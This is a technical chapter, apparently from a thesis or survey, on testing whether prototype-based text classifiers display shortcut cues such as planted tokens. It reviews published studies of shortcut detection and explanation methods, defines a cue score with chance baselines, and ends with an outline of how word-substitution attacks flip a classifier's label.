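A network could use the cue less after projection than before, so the tester has to repeat all the checks on the finished network. The tester must also use the mixed data when retraining the final layer after projection, or the layer will adapt to texts without the cue.

Projection can change a text network a great deal. When Friedrich and colleagues built Proto-Trex on the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, projection lowered accuracy from 93.4 to 87.2 percent on Yelp reviews and from 80.7 to 67.8 percent on toxic comments. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021), by contrast, found that projection made a negligible difference on photographs of birds and cars. Results from image networks therefore don't justify skipping the second round of checks on text.

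Some designs make other changes that can remove a cue from the prototypes. *ProtoryNet* (2020) projects its prototypes every ten passes through the data and, after training, deletes those that are rarely active on a validation set. If the validation set contains only ordinary texts, a prototype that responds to the cue will rarely be active and may be deleted. The validation set should therefore contain the cue as often as the training set does.

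A single training run isn't enough either. Bastings and colleagues report all their results from one run, which matters less because nine different combinations all reach 99.7 percent. But prototypes can end up on different texts in each run. In the CLIP version of Proto-Trex, the confidence interval for accuracy on toxic comments over five runs widened from ±0.01 points before projection to ±2.10 after. If accuracy varies this much, the classifier's use of the cue may vary too, so each run needs its own check.

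The number of prototypes matters for a similar reason. A network with 64 prototypes can give the texts with the cue their own cluster, but a network with two has to group them with other texts. Sourati and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64 prototypes, and found that networks with few prototypes were less robust to adversarial edits. They did not plant cues, but the same range would be sensible for a test with planted cues.

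Finally, the tester should record which prototypes have source texts that contain the cue. For two-token cues, the record should distinguish the complete cue from a single stray token. If one training text in six had the cue and the ten source texts were drawn at random, the chance that none of them contained it would be $(5/6)^{10}$, or 16 percent. Projection doesn't draw at random, but the figure shows that a cue-free set of prototypes would be unsurprising even if nothing in the training favoured one.

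Such a network can still pass every check if the encoder places texts with "#1" near ordinary favourable reviews. In that case, no selection of its prototypes could reveal the cue. If a network has cue prototypes but doesn't show them, the problem is its ranking. Without the record, we can't tell these two cases apart.

The way a network finds its source texts can also affect the record. The network in *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection* (2025) was trained on over 120,000 comments but, to save computing time, looks for the nearest text in only a random tenth of them. If 0.3 percent of the comments contained a cue, about 36 of the 12,000 in the sample would have it. A prototype in the middle of the cue texts could then move to a comment without the cue. In the word-level version of Proto-Trex, the displayed text only approximates the prototype,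 so finding the cue in that text is weaker evidence.

### Cues closer to real data

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) object that inserted letters and words are unrealistically explicit, easy to detect and unlikely to affect sophisticated language models. Real restaurant reviews rarely contain "#1", and real shortcuts seldom predict the correct label every time.

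A tester can answer part of this objection by weakening the cue. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) replaced actors' names in film reviews so that one name occurred only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2 on 24,862 reviews, only 0.3 percent of which contained a planted name. In the test, putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84.1 to 54.3 percent, and putting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 69.9 to 33.4 percent. When 1 percent of the training reviews had a planted name, the model misclassified every test review whose name contradicted its label. When only 0.1 percent had one, and only 80 percent of those names matched the label, accuracy still fell by 4 points.

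So a rare and unreliable cue can become a shortcut, at least in an ordinary classifier. It may be harder to see in a prototype network. Texts with the cue make up so little of the clustering loss that giving them a prototype would barely reduce it. If 0.3 percent of the texts contain the cue, ten randomly drawn source texts have only a 3 percent chance of including it.

Zhou and colleagues plant cues beyond fixed words. Their benchmark has seven types of cue, grouped as occurrence, style and concept. In the simplest, they insert "honestly" into Yelp reviews with a probability that rises in steps of 25 percentage points, from 0 percent for one star to 100 percent for five. Multiplying these probabilities by a setting between 0 and 1 makes the cue weaker. For the style cues, a language model rewrites the reviews. The concept cues combine a review of how a beer feels in the mouth with a comment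 on its smell or looks.

To check that a classifier uses the cue, they reverse the link in a second test set, so that "honestly" is most common in one-star reviews. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, with the cue at full strength. The first five rows are for Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, and the last two are for beer reviews with four.

| Group | Cue | Normal test set | Reversed test set |
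|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The word "honestly" | 63.4 | 36.4 |
| Occurrence | One of 15 phrases meaning "honestly" | 63.5 | 44.8 |
| Occurrence | A country or a city | 65.0 | 38.1 |
| Style | Formal or casual | 60.8 | 41.5 |
| Style | Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4 | 33.3 |
| Concept | A comment on smell or on looks | 78.8 | 66.4 |
| Concept | Praise or criticism of the smell | 91.2 | 69.5 |

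BERT used all seven shortcuts, and a literary style misled it as much as a fixed word did. The results also weaken the claim that simple cues are unlikely to affect larger models. On Yelp, the word "honestly" lowered Llama2-13B's macro F1 score, which weights each rating equally, from 0.72 to 0.16, and BERT's from 0.63 to 0.31. The smaller Llama2-7B's score fell by only 0.04.

The country and city cue would be a demanding test for a prototype display because Zhou and colleagues used different place names for training and testing. A review that names one country might match a prototype that names another, and the reader would have to notice that both name a country. A record of source texts would have to note any country name, not just one particular word. Style could be easier to show with prototypes than with highlighted words, because a reader can see that two whole texts both sound like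 Shakespeare.

These cues are more realistic, but they make it harder to know whether the classifier relied on the cue for a single text. A three-star review contains "honestly" half the time. On the reversed Yelp sets, BERT's accuracy was still well above the 20 percent expected from guessing, so it also relied on what the reviews said. The drop in accuracy shows that the cue matters on average, but not whether it decided a particular review. Rewriting may also change the correct rating of some texts, particularly lukewarm reviews, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

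### Shortcuts that nobody planted

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for shortcuts already in the data and then tested whether a classifier used them. They worked mainly with MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

The language model GPT-4o reads samples of the training data without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks whether a text contains it. For MNLI it proposed 625 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava then tested which of these were linked to a label, repeated the test on held-out data, and kept the ten best.

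So far, the method only finds correlations in the data. To test whether a classifier depends on a pattern, the method uses GPT-4o to make small edits that remove the pattern but should leave the correct label unchanged. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. A pattern counts as used if the edits lower the predicted probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

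In all three training runs, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, used six. The largest effect came from sentence pairs that share more than two words. Both models were more likely to predict that the second sentence of such a pair follows from the first, and removing the overlap lowered that probability by 15 points. Three patterns linked to contradictions affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data. A tester who confirms that an ordinary classifier uses a shortcut therefore can't assume that a prototype network trained on the same texts uses it too.

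The pattern most strongly linked to a label has "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high with this pattern as without it, yet it failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. They are right, but this pattern is weak evidence for that conclusion. The edits lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the patterns that passed, and 27 edited pairs were too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. RoBERTa's lack of response to the three other patterns is better evidence.

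On film reviews, by contrast, BERT used none of the word patterns tested. The method found ten patterns each for SST-2 and IMDB, such as "terrible" in negative reviews, and had enough texts to test five and eight of them, respectively. The average changes were 0.26 and 0.67 points. This makes sense because the edits keep the review's verdict, and people use words like "terrible" to express it. Sentiment classifiers may still use other shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues kept a phrase fixed, replaced the text around it with neutral passages, and found that BERT treated "because he's" as a sign of a negative film review. However, their edited texts are often ungrammatical, so the classifier may behave differently on real ones.

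On online comments labelled for toxicity, both models used all ten patterns. Most were mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation, which shouldn't make a comment toxic. But the largest effect, about 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot", which a toxicity classifier should arguably respond to. Someone therefore has to decide which natural patterns are shortcuts.

A human reviewer found that 94 out of 100 edits had kept the correct label. When a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. Because every pattern has to be a line of code, the method can't find shortcuts based on topic or style.

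### Why made-up tokens are still useful

A made-up token avoids these problems. It has no meaning, so it can't be a legitimate reason for a label. The tester knows exactly which texts contain it, can delete it without rewriting anything, and can make it decide the classifier's output on close to 100 percent of texts. Each of the more realistic cues lacks at least one of these properties. A test of explanations needs them all, because otherwise a mismatch between the display and the cue could come from a flaw in either one.

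A display that reveals "#1" may still miss a rarer cue, such as an actor's name in 0.3 percent of the reviews, so success proves little. Failure to reveal "#1" is more informative, because that cue decided how nearly every text was classified and there was ample opportunity to show it. But a display that fails this test might still reveal a shared style, which a reader can recognize without finding a particular word.

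It therefore makes sense to start with a made-up token and try harder cues only if the display reveals that token. The next cue could be a real word such as "airport", planted at first in every sixth review and later in fewer, including some positive ones. Natural shortcuts can come last, after edits have confirmed that this particular prototype network uses them.

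## Measuring whether the nearest prototypes show the shortcut

Once a tester knows that a network follows the planted cue, the next step is to take the reviews where "#1" decides the label and count how often at least one displayed prototype contains "#1".

### The cue score

Call it a hit when at least one displayed prototype contains the cue. The hit rate is the share of test texts with a hit, and the cue score is the difference between two hit rates:

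$$\text{cue score} = H_{\text{cue}} - H_{\text{free}} .$$

$H_{\text{cue}}$ is the hit rate for texts that contain the cue, and $H_{\text{free}}$ is the hit rate for texts that get the same predicted label but don't contain it. Suppose a network predicts "positive" for 200 reviews that contain "#1", and 150 of their displays include a prototype with "#1". It also predicts "positive" for 200 reviews without "#1", and 60 of their displays include such a prototype. The hit rates are 75 and 30 percent, so the cue score is 45 points.

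Comparing the displays before and after deleting "#1" from each review can mislead, because the deletion can also change the label. Without the token, the network labels "The soup #1 was cold" negative and displays complaints. No complaint in the training data contains "#1", so the token would disappear from the display even if the network showed the same three favourable reviews next to every positive label. Such a network could score 100 points on the before-and-after comparison and zero on the cue score. Deletion does work for reviews that praise the soup and contain "#1", because their label stays positive, but the cue didn't decide the label in those reviews.

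A tester should report both hit rates along with the score. If both are 100 percent, the reader always sees "#1" and can't tell from the display for which reviews it determined the prediction.

In *MD-ProTector*, the detector of machine-written text, 83.7 percent of the texts that the network assigns to one of its prototypes for human writing contain "I", "we" or another first-person word. Human texts from the same sources that it assigns to other prototypes use such words just as often. Without this comparison, first-person words would look like a distinctive feature of the prototype.

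### What chance alone would produce

In the planting protocol, one training text in six carries the cue. Three texts drawn at random include it at least once with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^3 = 42\%.$$

A hit rate of 40 percent is slightly lower than randomly drawn training texts would achieve. The chance level rises with the number of prototypes displayed, from 17 percent for one to 52 percent for four and 84 percent for ten.

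These figures count either token, "#0" or "#1". Only one training text in twelve contains "#1", so three random texts include that token 23 percent of the time. But every text that contains "#1" has a positive label. If the original data are balanced, one positive text in six contains "#1", and a display of three random positive prototypes again has a 42 percent chance of including it.

After training, the prototypes are fixed and the tester can count how many contain the cue. If $c$ of the $m$ prototypes do, and the display picks $k$ at random, the chance of a hit is

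$$1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{m}{k} .$$

For ten prototypes and a display of three, this gives:

| Prototypes containing the cue | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 92% |

The 42 percent is the right baseline for judging the whole procedure, including how training chose the prototypes, and the table is the right one for judging the ranking alone. A network with two cue prototypes and a hit rate of 50 percent is above the 42 percent but slightly below the table's value, so its training has included the cue among the prototypes, but its ranking doesn't put them among the nearest when they matter.

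With 200 texts in each group, the cue score of 45 points has a margin of error of about 9 points. That margin accounts only for variation in the choice of test texts. All 400 displays use the same ten prototypes, and another training run could produce ten different ones. Testing five networks on 200 texts each is therefore more informative than testing one network on 1,000.

### A cue that is there and a cue that a reader can find

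A hit means that the cue appears somewhere on the screen. If the screen shows three 60-word restaurant reviews, the reader may mistake a single "#1" among the 180 words for a typing error.

A stricter count requires the cue to appear in at least two of the three displayed texts, since readers are likely to notice repetition. This lowers the chance level from 42 to 7 percent. Even this count is only a substitute for a direct test, in which readers see the input, the label and the prototypes and are asked to name the feature the network relies on. Some of the displays should come from a network trained without the cue, to measure how often readers name a shortcut that doesn't exist.

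Some cues are harder to count than a token. Ravuru and Srivastava also look for structural patterns, such as text length, punctuation density or the share of capitalized words. Each pattern comes with code that checks for it, so a tester can run the same code on the displayed prototypes. If long reviews tend to be negative and the display shows three long complaints, that counts as a hit, even though few readers would think of length as the shortcut.

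A prototype can contain a shortcut without its heat map clearly showing it. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) trained the image network ProtoPNet on traffic signs after placing a yellow square, like a sticky note, on every stop sign in the training data. The network recognized all stop signs with the square but only 6.5 percent of those without it, so it clearly relied on the square. All ten stop-sign prototypes came from training images with the square, so the hit rate and the chance level are both 100 percent. But the heat maps that ProtoPNet lays over its prototypes to mark the part that counts didn't clearly pick out the square in any of the ten. Two of them seemed to touch part of it.

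No published study appears to have done the same with text, planting a cue in a text prototype network and scoring the prototypes it displays. The closest evidence comes from ordinary text classifiers, whose predictions researchers explained afterwards by retrieving related training texts. This resembles a prototype display, especially when the search is for nearby embeddings. Unlike prototypes, the retrieved texts play no part in computing the label, so they may miss something the classifier uses. On the other hand, the search can choose from the entire training set, while a prototype network has only ten or so prototypes.

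### Ratings in film reviews

Some IMDB film reviews include the reviewer's score, as in "great movie, 6/10." A sentiment classifier can rely on that number instead of the rest of the text. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that all contained a rating.

They first checked that the classifier used the ratings. Deleting the rating flipped 9 percent of the predictions. Subtracting it from 10, so that a 1 became a 9, flipped 34 percent. Giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 flipped 38 percent. The ratings clearly affect the predictions, but they are a much weaker shortcut than "#1", which determines nearly every label.

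Pezeshkpour and colleagues then compared several ways to find the shortcut. Some methods highlight words in the test review. Others retrieve training texts, either the most influential (those estimated to have the largest effect on the prediction) or the most similar (those with the nearest embeddings). Combined methods retrieve training texts and then look for the important words in them. Each method produced five words per test review and succeeded if one of them was a number from 1 to 10.

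The table's last column covers a second shortcut, word overlap between two sentences, explained in the next part. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks combinations that don't apply.

| Method | Film ratings | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Test text, words highlighted by gradients | 64.0 | – |
| Test text, words highlighted by integrated gradients | 78.0 | – |
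| Influential training texts alone | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| Influential texts, gradients | 98.0 | 37.9 |
| Influential texts, integrated gradients | 78.0 | 39.5 |
| Influential texts, word comparison | 48.0 | – |
| Similar texts, gradients | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Similar texts, integrated gradients | 53.0 | 80.9 |
| Similar texts, word comparison | 99.0 | – |

The winning method takes the 10% of training texts most similar to the test review and the 10% least similar (500 texts each), then trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words. The words with the largest weights are those that best distinguish the similar texts. For 99 of the 100 reviews, these words included a number that could be a rating.

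The zero for influential texts alone is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Pezeshkpour and colleagues extracted five words from whole texts by giving every word the same importance and counting, which presumably favours words like "the". A person reading the same texts might do better. The table also has no row for similar texts alone, the method closest to a prototype display.

The score of 99 is an $H_{\text{cue}}$ with no $H_{\text{free}}$ to compare it with, because every test review contained a rating. A method that returned "8" for every review would have scored 100. And since most predictions stayed the same however the rating was changed, the method must often have returned a number for reviews in which the rating didn't decide the prediction. The result shows that similar texts contain enough information to find the shortcut, but not that they contain enough to identify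 which predictions depended on it.

### Word overlap, which highlighting cannot show

The result reverses for the other shortcut. In natural language inference, the task behind the MNLI sentence pairs, classifiers often decide that the second sentence follows from the first just because it uses the same words. For example, they conclude from "The banker is in a tall building" that the banker is tall.

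HANS, a test set built to catch this mistake, contains pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. Highlighting words in such a pair does not help find the shortcut, because every word of the second sentence is shared, whether or not the method marks it.

Training pairs don't have this limitation. Their second sentences usually contain some new words, so a method that marks only the shared words gives the reader some evidence of the shortcut. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 ordinary sentence pairs, took HANS pairs that it wrongly accepted, and checked whether the top word in the retrieved training pair occurred in both of that pair's sentences. It did up to 80.9 percent of the time when they retrieved training pairs by similarity, and at most 39.5 percent when they retrieved them by influence. This is encouraging for prototype networks, which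 also select by similarity, though the result still depends on marking words within the retrieved pair.

Retrieved texts seem to work better without highlighting when the shortcut is in the structure of the text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, Pezeshkpour and colleagues read the most influential training examples for wrong answers and noticed that they often had the same structure as the test question. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", one such example was a question about whether one kind of basil is the same as another. They then changed test questions from "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23 percent of the answers reversed.

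When Pezeshkpour and colleagues read influential tweets in full from a set labelled for hate speech, they noticed nothing unusual until a combined method highlighted tokens such as "!", "@" and "white". Masking "white" flipped 33.3 percent of the predictions in tweets that contained it, and masking "!" flipped 7.6 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for a random token.

### What readers found

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether people could identify cues planted in film reviews. In one task, they inserted neutral adjectives such as "cinematic" or "bizarre" into positive training reviews. In another, common first names marked positive reviews. In a third, male pronouns marked positive reviews and female pronouns marked negative ones. Nine graduate students who had worked with similar models looked at ten misclassified reviews per task and tried to name the cue. They could also enter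 their own texts and see the predicted label.

| Explanation | Cues identified | Texts tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training texts | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Test review with highlighted words | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential texts with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who saw only whole training texts gave up early. Only nine people took part, and each used each method once, so the gap between 31.6 and 47.0 percent could be due to chance. The 3.7 percent is harder to dismiss, because the participants were specialists who knew that a shortcut existed and that it consisted of particular words.

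A prototype display should be somewhat easier to use than this, because restaurant reviews of two or three sentences are shorter than IMDB reviews, and readers get to know the prototypes as they recur. But a display of whole texts with nothing marked is still closest to the condition in which almost everyone failed.

### Colour words, and then "not"

Nearest neighbours can also expose a shortcut that nobody planted. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on 1,666 sentence pairs from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset built from image captions. For each test pair, they found the training pairs whose last-layer embeddings were nearest.

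In one test pair, the first sentence describes a man in white and orange shirts jumping into the air, and the second says his feet aren't touching the ground. The second sentence follows from the first, but BERT predicted a contradiction. The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions and all mentioned colours: boxers in purple and black, a woman in a purple dress, another in purple shorts and a brown vest, and a runner in purple and black. Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT had linked colour words to contradiction. They checked with LIME, which removes words from the input and uses the changes in the prediction to estimate which words mattered. LIME ranked the colours among the most important.

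A program that counts how often the test pair's own words appear in the neighbours would have undervalued this display, because only one neighbour repeats a colour from the pair. All four contain "purple", which the pair doesn't, but a reader can see that white, orange and purple are all colours. When the cue is a category such as colour, the tester therefore needs a list of the category's members or a human judge.

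Rajani and colleagues then trained BERT on an enlarged set of 8,330 pairs that included counterfactuals, which are pairs that people had rewritten as little as possible to change the correct label. BERT now classified the jumping man pair correctly. But it misclassified another pair that it had correctly labelled neutral before, and all four neighbours of that pair had "not" in the second sentence. LIME again highlighted that word. The rewriting had raised the frequency of "not" in the training data from about 37 to about 60 percent, and BERT's accuracy fell by 10 percent on pairs that contain a negation and whose second sentence follows from the first.

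If 60 percent of the pairs contain "not", four random pairs all contain it 13 percent of the time, and at least one does 97 percent of the time. One display with "not" in all four neighbours is therefore weak evidence of the shortcut, and the drop in accuracy is much better evidence. After the second round of training, all four neighbours of the jumping man also contained a negation, yet their label was correct and so was BERT's.

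Neighbours can also reveal a shortcut through their labels. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10 percent of the original training pairs, then looked for test pairs on which BERT's prediction disagreed with the label of the nearest neighbour. Those neighbours included 73 percent of the mislabelled pairs, and 84 percent of those neighbours were mislabelled. In a planted-cue experiment, about half of the training texts that contain the cue look mislabelled, because the cue determines their label regardless of what they say. If a network displays "The soup #1 was cold" as a typical positive review, the reader will know that something is wrong, even without guessing that "#1" is the cause. A tester should record whether readers noticed the contradiction or found the cue.

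### Finding the word behind the match

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, used neighbours to measure the importance of words instead of showing the neighbours to anyone. At each layer of a classifier, they looked up the 75 training texts most similar to the input. The share of these neighbours that belong to the predicted class is the conformity, $c(x)$. The importance of word $i$ is how much the conformity drops without it:

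$$g_i = c(x) - c(x_{-i}) ,$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text with word $i$ removed. For example, if 72 of 75 neighbours are contradictions with "nobody" in the sentence and only 30 without it, the importance of "nobody" is 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56.

They tried this on SNLI with an LSTM classifier and 15 words that earlier research had linked to one of the labels. The usual method measures the drop in the classifier's confidence when a word is removed. The table shows the average rank of some of the words, where 1 is the most important word in the sentence.

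| Word | Linked label | Rank by neighbours | Rank by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | Contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| cat | Contradiction | 1.42 | 3.62 |
| no | Contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| tall | Neutral | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| competition | Neutral | 2.33 | 5.56 |
| outside | Follows | 4.08 | 4.80 |

The neighbour method ranked 14 of the 15 words higher than the confidence method did, and the two tied on "nobody". Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that the neighbour method is better at diagnosing bias. That assumes the classifier relied on all 15 words, which the study didn't establish independently. The neighbour method can also miss words that matter. If a review praises a film in four different ways, removing any one of them doesn't change the neighbours, so no word gets a high score.

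Wallace and colleagues found no nearest training texts that a person could understand as explanations, either on SNLI or on film reviews. Rajani and colleagues did find such texts on SNLI, but they used BERT as the encoder and picked their examples from its mistakes. These conflicting findings are impressions, since neither paper reports the share of displays in which a reader could see the pattern.

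A tester can adapt the method to a prototype network. With only three displayed prototypes, the share that belongs to the predicted class is too coarse, but the similarity to each prototype is not. For a displayed prototype $j$, the effect of word $i$ on the match is

$$r_{ij} = s_j(x) - s_j(x_{-i}) .$$

Suppose "The soup #1 was cold" has a similarity of 0.80 to a displayed review. If deleting "#1" lowers this to 0.35, but deleting "soup" lowers it only to 0.74, the match depends mainly on "#1". This test takes one extra encoder run per word. It works even when the prototype doesn't contain "#1", so that reading it wouldn't reveal the shortcut. In that case the deletion test, not the prototype, reveals the shortcut, so the tester should score displays both with and without the deletion results.

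### From thousands of neighbours to ten prototypes

The methods that did well used a lot of text. The word comparison used 1,000 training reviews for each test review, but a network with ten prototypes can't supply that many.

The loss is greatest for rare cues, which ten prototypes are unlikely to include. If 15 of 5,000 training texts (0.3 percent) contain an actor's name, a neighbour search can still return several of them for a new review that contains the same name.

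*MD-ProTector* provides some direct evidence on whether text prototypes pick up surface features. Its network has eight prototypes for human writing and eight for machine writing. The paper measures 21 features of every test text, such as quotation marks, questions and sentence length. It predicts these features from the text's source, for example Yelp or a news site, then adds the prototype that the text belongs to and records how much the prediction error falls. The paper trains the network with and without a loss term that makes each prototype stand for a different variety of text within its class.

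| Grouping | Error reduction, machine texts | Error reduction, human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, with the special loss | 20.16% | 5.90% |
| Prototypes, without it | 0.58% | 0.18% |
| Clusters of embeddings, no prototype training | 11.74–13.49% | 0.51–0.67% |

Without the special loss, knowing the prototype gave almost no information about how a machine text was written, and simple clusters were much more informative. Two more training runs of each version gave similar results. The average of the detection rates for human and machine texts was 95.14 percent with the loss and 94.78 percent without it. Two networks can therefore detect machine text about equally well while the prototypes of one carry about 35 times as much information about surface features as those of the other. The experiment included no planted cue and no test of whether the detector relied on any of the 21 features,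 so it doesn't yield a cue score. It suggests that cue scores will vary with the training loss, and that a result for one design won't hold for all of them.

A program could also work around the shortage of text by comparing the words in the 100 training texts nearest each prototype with those in the rest of the data. If "#1" is in 80 of the 100, the display can list it next to the prototype. This restores some of what made the word comparison successful, provided that the prototypes sort texts by such features.

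With a small set, a person can read all ten prototypes and check each one for odd tokens before the network is used, which nobody can do with 5,000 possible neighbours.

### Shorter prototypes

A hit is more informative when the display shows a span instead of the whole text. If a training review has 200 words and the display shows ten of them, a random span contains an inserted token one time in twenty. The probability that a prototype shows the token by chance then falls from 1/6 to 1/120, and the probability that at least one of three prototypes does falls from 42 to 2.5 percent. If the displayed spans contain "#1", luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The reader also has 30 words to search instead of 600.

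*Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* presents the ProtoLens network's ten prototypes for IMDB reviews as short sentences about topics such as acting, humour or the storyline. A planted token would stand out in such a sentence. A summary like "humour" would hide the token, because whoever wrote the summary would probably leave out a word that made no sense.

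Word-level prototypes have two weaknesses as evidence. In Proto-Trex, the vector of each displayed word also reflects the rest of its sentence, so "#1" can affect the match without being highlighted. And when Friedrich and colleagues let an attention layer choose the words to compare, it tended to pick punctuation and stop words like "the". A reader who sees a highlighted "!" can't tell whether the network has learned a shortcut, as BERT did on the tweets, or whether the highlight only reflects the attention layer's tendency to pick punctuation. Word-level prototypes therefore need the comparison with cue-free texts as much as whole reviews do. Friedrich and colleagues got higher accuracy and more readable displays with a sliding window over neighbouring words.

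Spans are less suited to cues that are spread across more text, such as ordered pairs of tokens, word overlap between two sentences or a literary style.

### Replacing a prototype that shows the shortcut

If the display works and the reader finds a prototype that contains "#1", Proto-Trex lets them remove it, replace it with their own sentence, or have the network learn a new one. After a removal or replacement, Proto-Trex retrains only the final layer.

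Friedrich and colleagues tried these edits on a Yelp network with a long-winded, redundant prototype about horrible customer service. The user preferred "They offer a bad service."

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.64% |
| Retrain the final layer only | 93.64% |
| Shorten the prototype | 93.64% |
| Remove it | 93.61% |
| Replace it with the user's sentence | 93.78% |
| Add the user's sentence, keep the old prototype | 93.79% |
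| Learn a new prototype from scratch | 93.80% |
| Fine-tune the old prototype | 93.81% |

Users can also make a soft replacement, in which a loss term pulls the prototype towards their sentence until the similarity reaches a level they set between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the network ended up with the same prototype as when it learned one from scratch, a complaint about terrible delivery service, because any two clearly negative reviews already have a similarity above 0.5. At 1.0, it adopted the user's sentence. Accuracy was 93.81 percent at 0.5 and 93.79 percent at 1.0.

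All these figures lie within 0.2 points of each other, which is about how much the accuracy of such a network varies between training runs. Users can thus change the explanation without a noticeable loss of accuracy, which was the purpose of the experiment. However, deleting a prototype may not remove a shortcut. Deleting an influential prototype lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, so the remaining nine could replace it almost perfectly, and they may be able to reproduce a shortcut just as well.

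This can happen because the encoder hasn't changed, so "#1" still moves the embedding as before. Suppose a complaint has a score gap of −1.6 and adding "#1" raises the gap by 2.4, which makes the label positive. The prototype that contains the token contributes 1.5 of that increase, and the other favourable prototypes, which "#1" also brings closer, contribute 0.9. Replacing the prototype that contains "#1" with a sentence whose similarity to the complaint doesn't change when the token is added leaves a gap of −0.7, and the label is negative again. But if retraining the final layer on the same data doubles the effect of "#1" through the other prototypes to 1.8, the gap becomes +0.2 and the label is positive again, even though the cue score is now zero because no prototype contains "#1".

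Gautam and colleagues observed this in their image network. When they removed the two prototypes that seemed to react to the yellow square, accuracy on stop signs with the square fell from 100 to 21.6 percent. Retraining the last layer brought it back to 88.8 percent, while accuracy on clean stop signs stayed at 38.2 percent. The other eight prototypes had therefore also encoded the square. The imprecise heat maps that hid this occur only in image networks, but text networks also have a shared encoder and a retrained last layer.

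Other image studies give more reason for optimism about what users can see. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), laypeople looked for and removed prototypes that focused entirely on coloured patches added to bird photographs. At least one prototype clearly showed an orange patch. The study also found that removed prototypes can return after ordinary retraining, because their weights can grow back. Its own method selects a final layer that doesn't use these prototypes from a set of about equally good ones. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

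Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, retrain the encoder as well. A user looks at the images that activate each prototype most and flags the ones that show a confound, such as a blue square. The program cuts out the flagged part and adds its embedding to a set $\mathcal{F}_y$ of forbidden concepts for class $y$. Further training then includes a forgetting loss,

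$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v} \sum_{y} \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}^y,\, f \in \mathcal{F}_y} \mathrm{act}(p, f) ,$$

where $v$ is the number of classes, $\mathcal{P}^y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$, and $\mathrm{act}$ is high when a prototype is close to a forbidden concept. The loss penalizes the worst offender in each class, so the network can't simply learn the same prototype again. Users repeat the procedure until they find no more confounds.

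Bontempelli and colleagues reason that a confound can affect the output only if the prototypes respond to it. This is correct, but users can flag only what they can see, and they would not have flagged the eight remaining stop-sign prototypes. A text version would work best if users flagged spans, because flagging a whole review for containing "#1" would also forbid everything else in it, including the praise for the food.

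After any such edit, the tester has to repeat the check on the all-cue test set, where a network that no longer uses "#1" should get about 50 percent right. If it still gets 99 percent right and the cue score has dropped to zero, the edit has made matters worse, because the network still uses the shortcut but the display no longer shows it. The remaining option is to remove the cue from the training data, or give it to both classes equally often, and retrain the encoder. The tester then has to look for new cues as well as the old one, because training on the counterfactual pairs stopped BERT from relying on colours but led it to rely on "not".

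## Attacking the prediction with word and character edits

A planted cue tests the display against one feature that the tester chose in advance, but an attack doesn't require choosing a feature. A program edits words or characters until the predicted label changes, and the edits show what the prediction depended on. If replacing "airport" with "aerodrome" changes the predicted label from complaint to praise, the tester has found a shortcut that nobody planted. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors, and it measures how easily the predictions can be changed.

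### How an attack finds an edit

Suppose a network correctly labels "The soup was great but the service was slow" as positive, with 77 percent probability. A word-substitution attack takes four steps.

1. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the probability of the correct label drops. If the probability falls to 40 percent without "great" and to 75 percent without "soup", "great" ranks higher.
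2. It proposes substitutes for the top-ranked word, such as "fine", "terrific" and "large".
3. It discards substitutes that don't fit the meaning or the grammar, here "large".
4. It tries the rest. If one of them flips the label, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the probability most and moves on to the next word.

The program needs the network's output probabilities but no access to its inner workings, which makes this a black-box attack.

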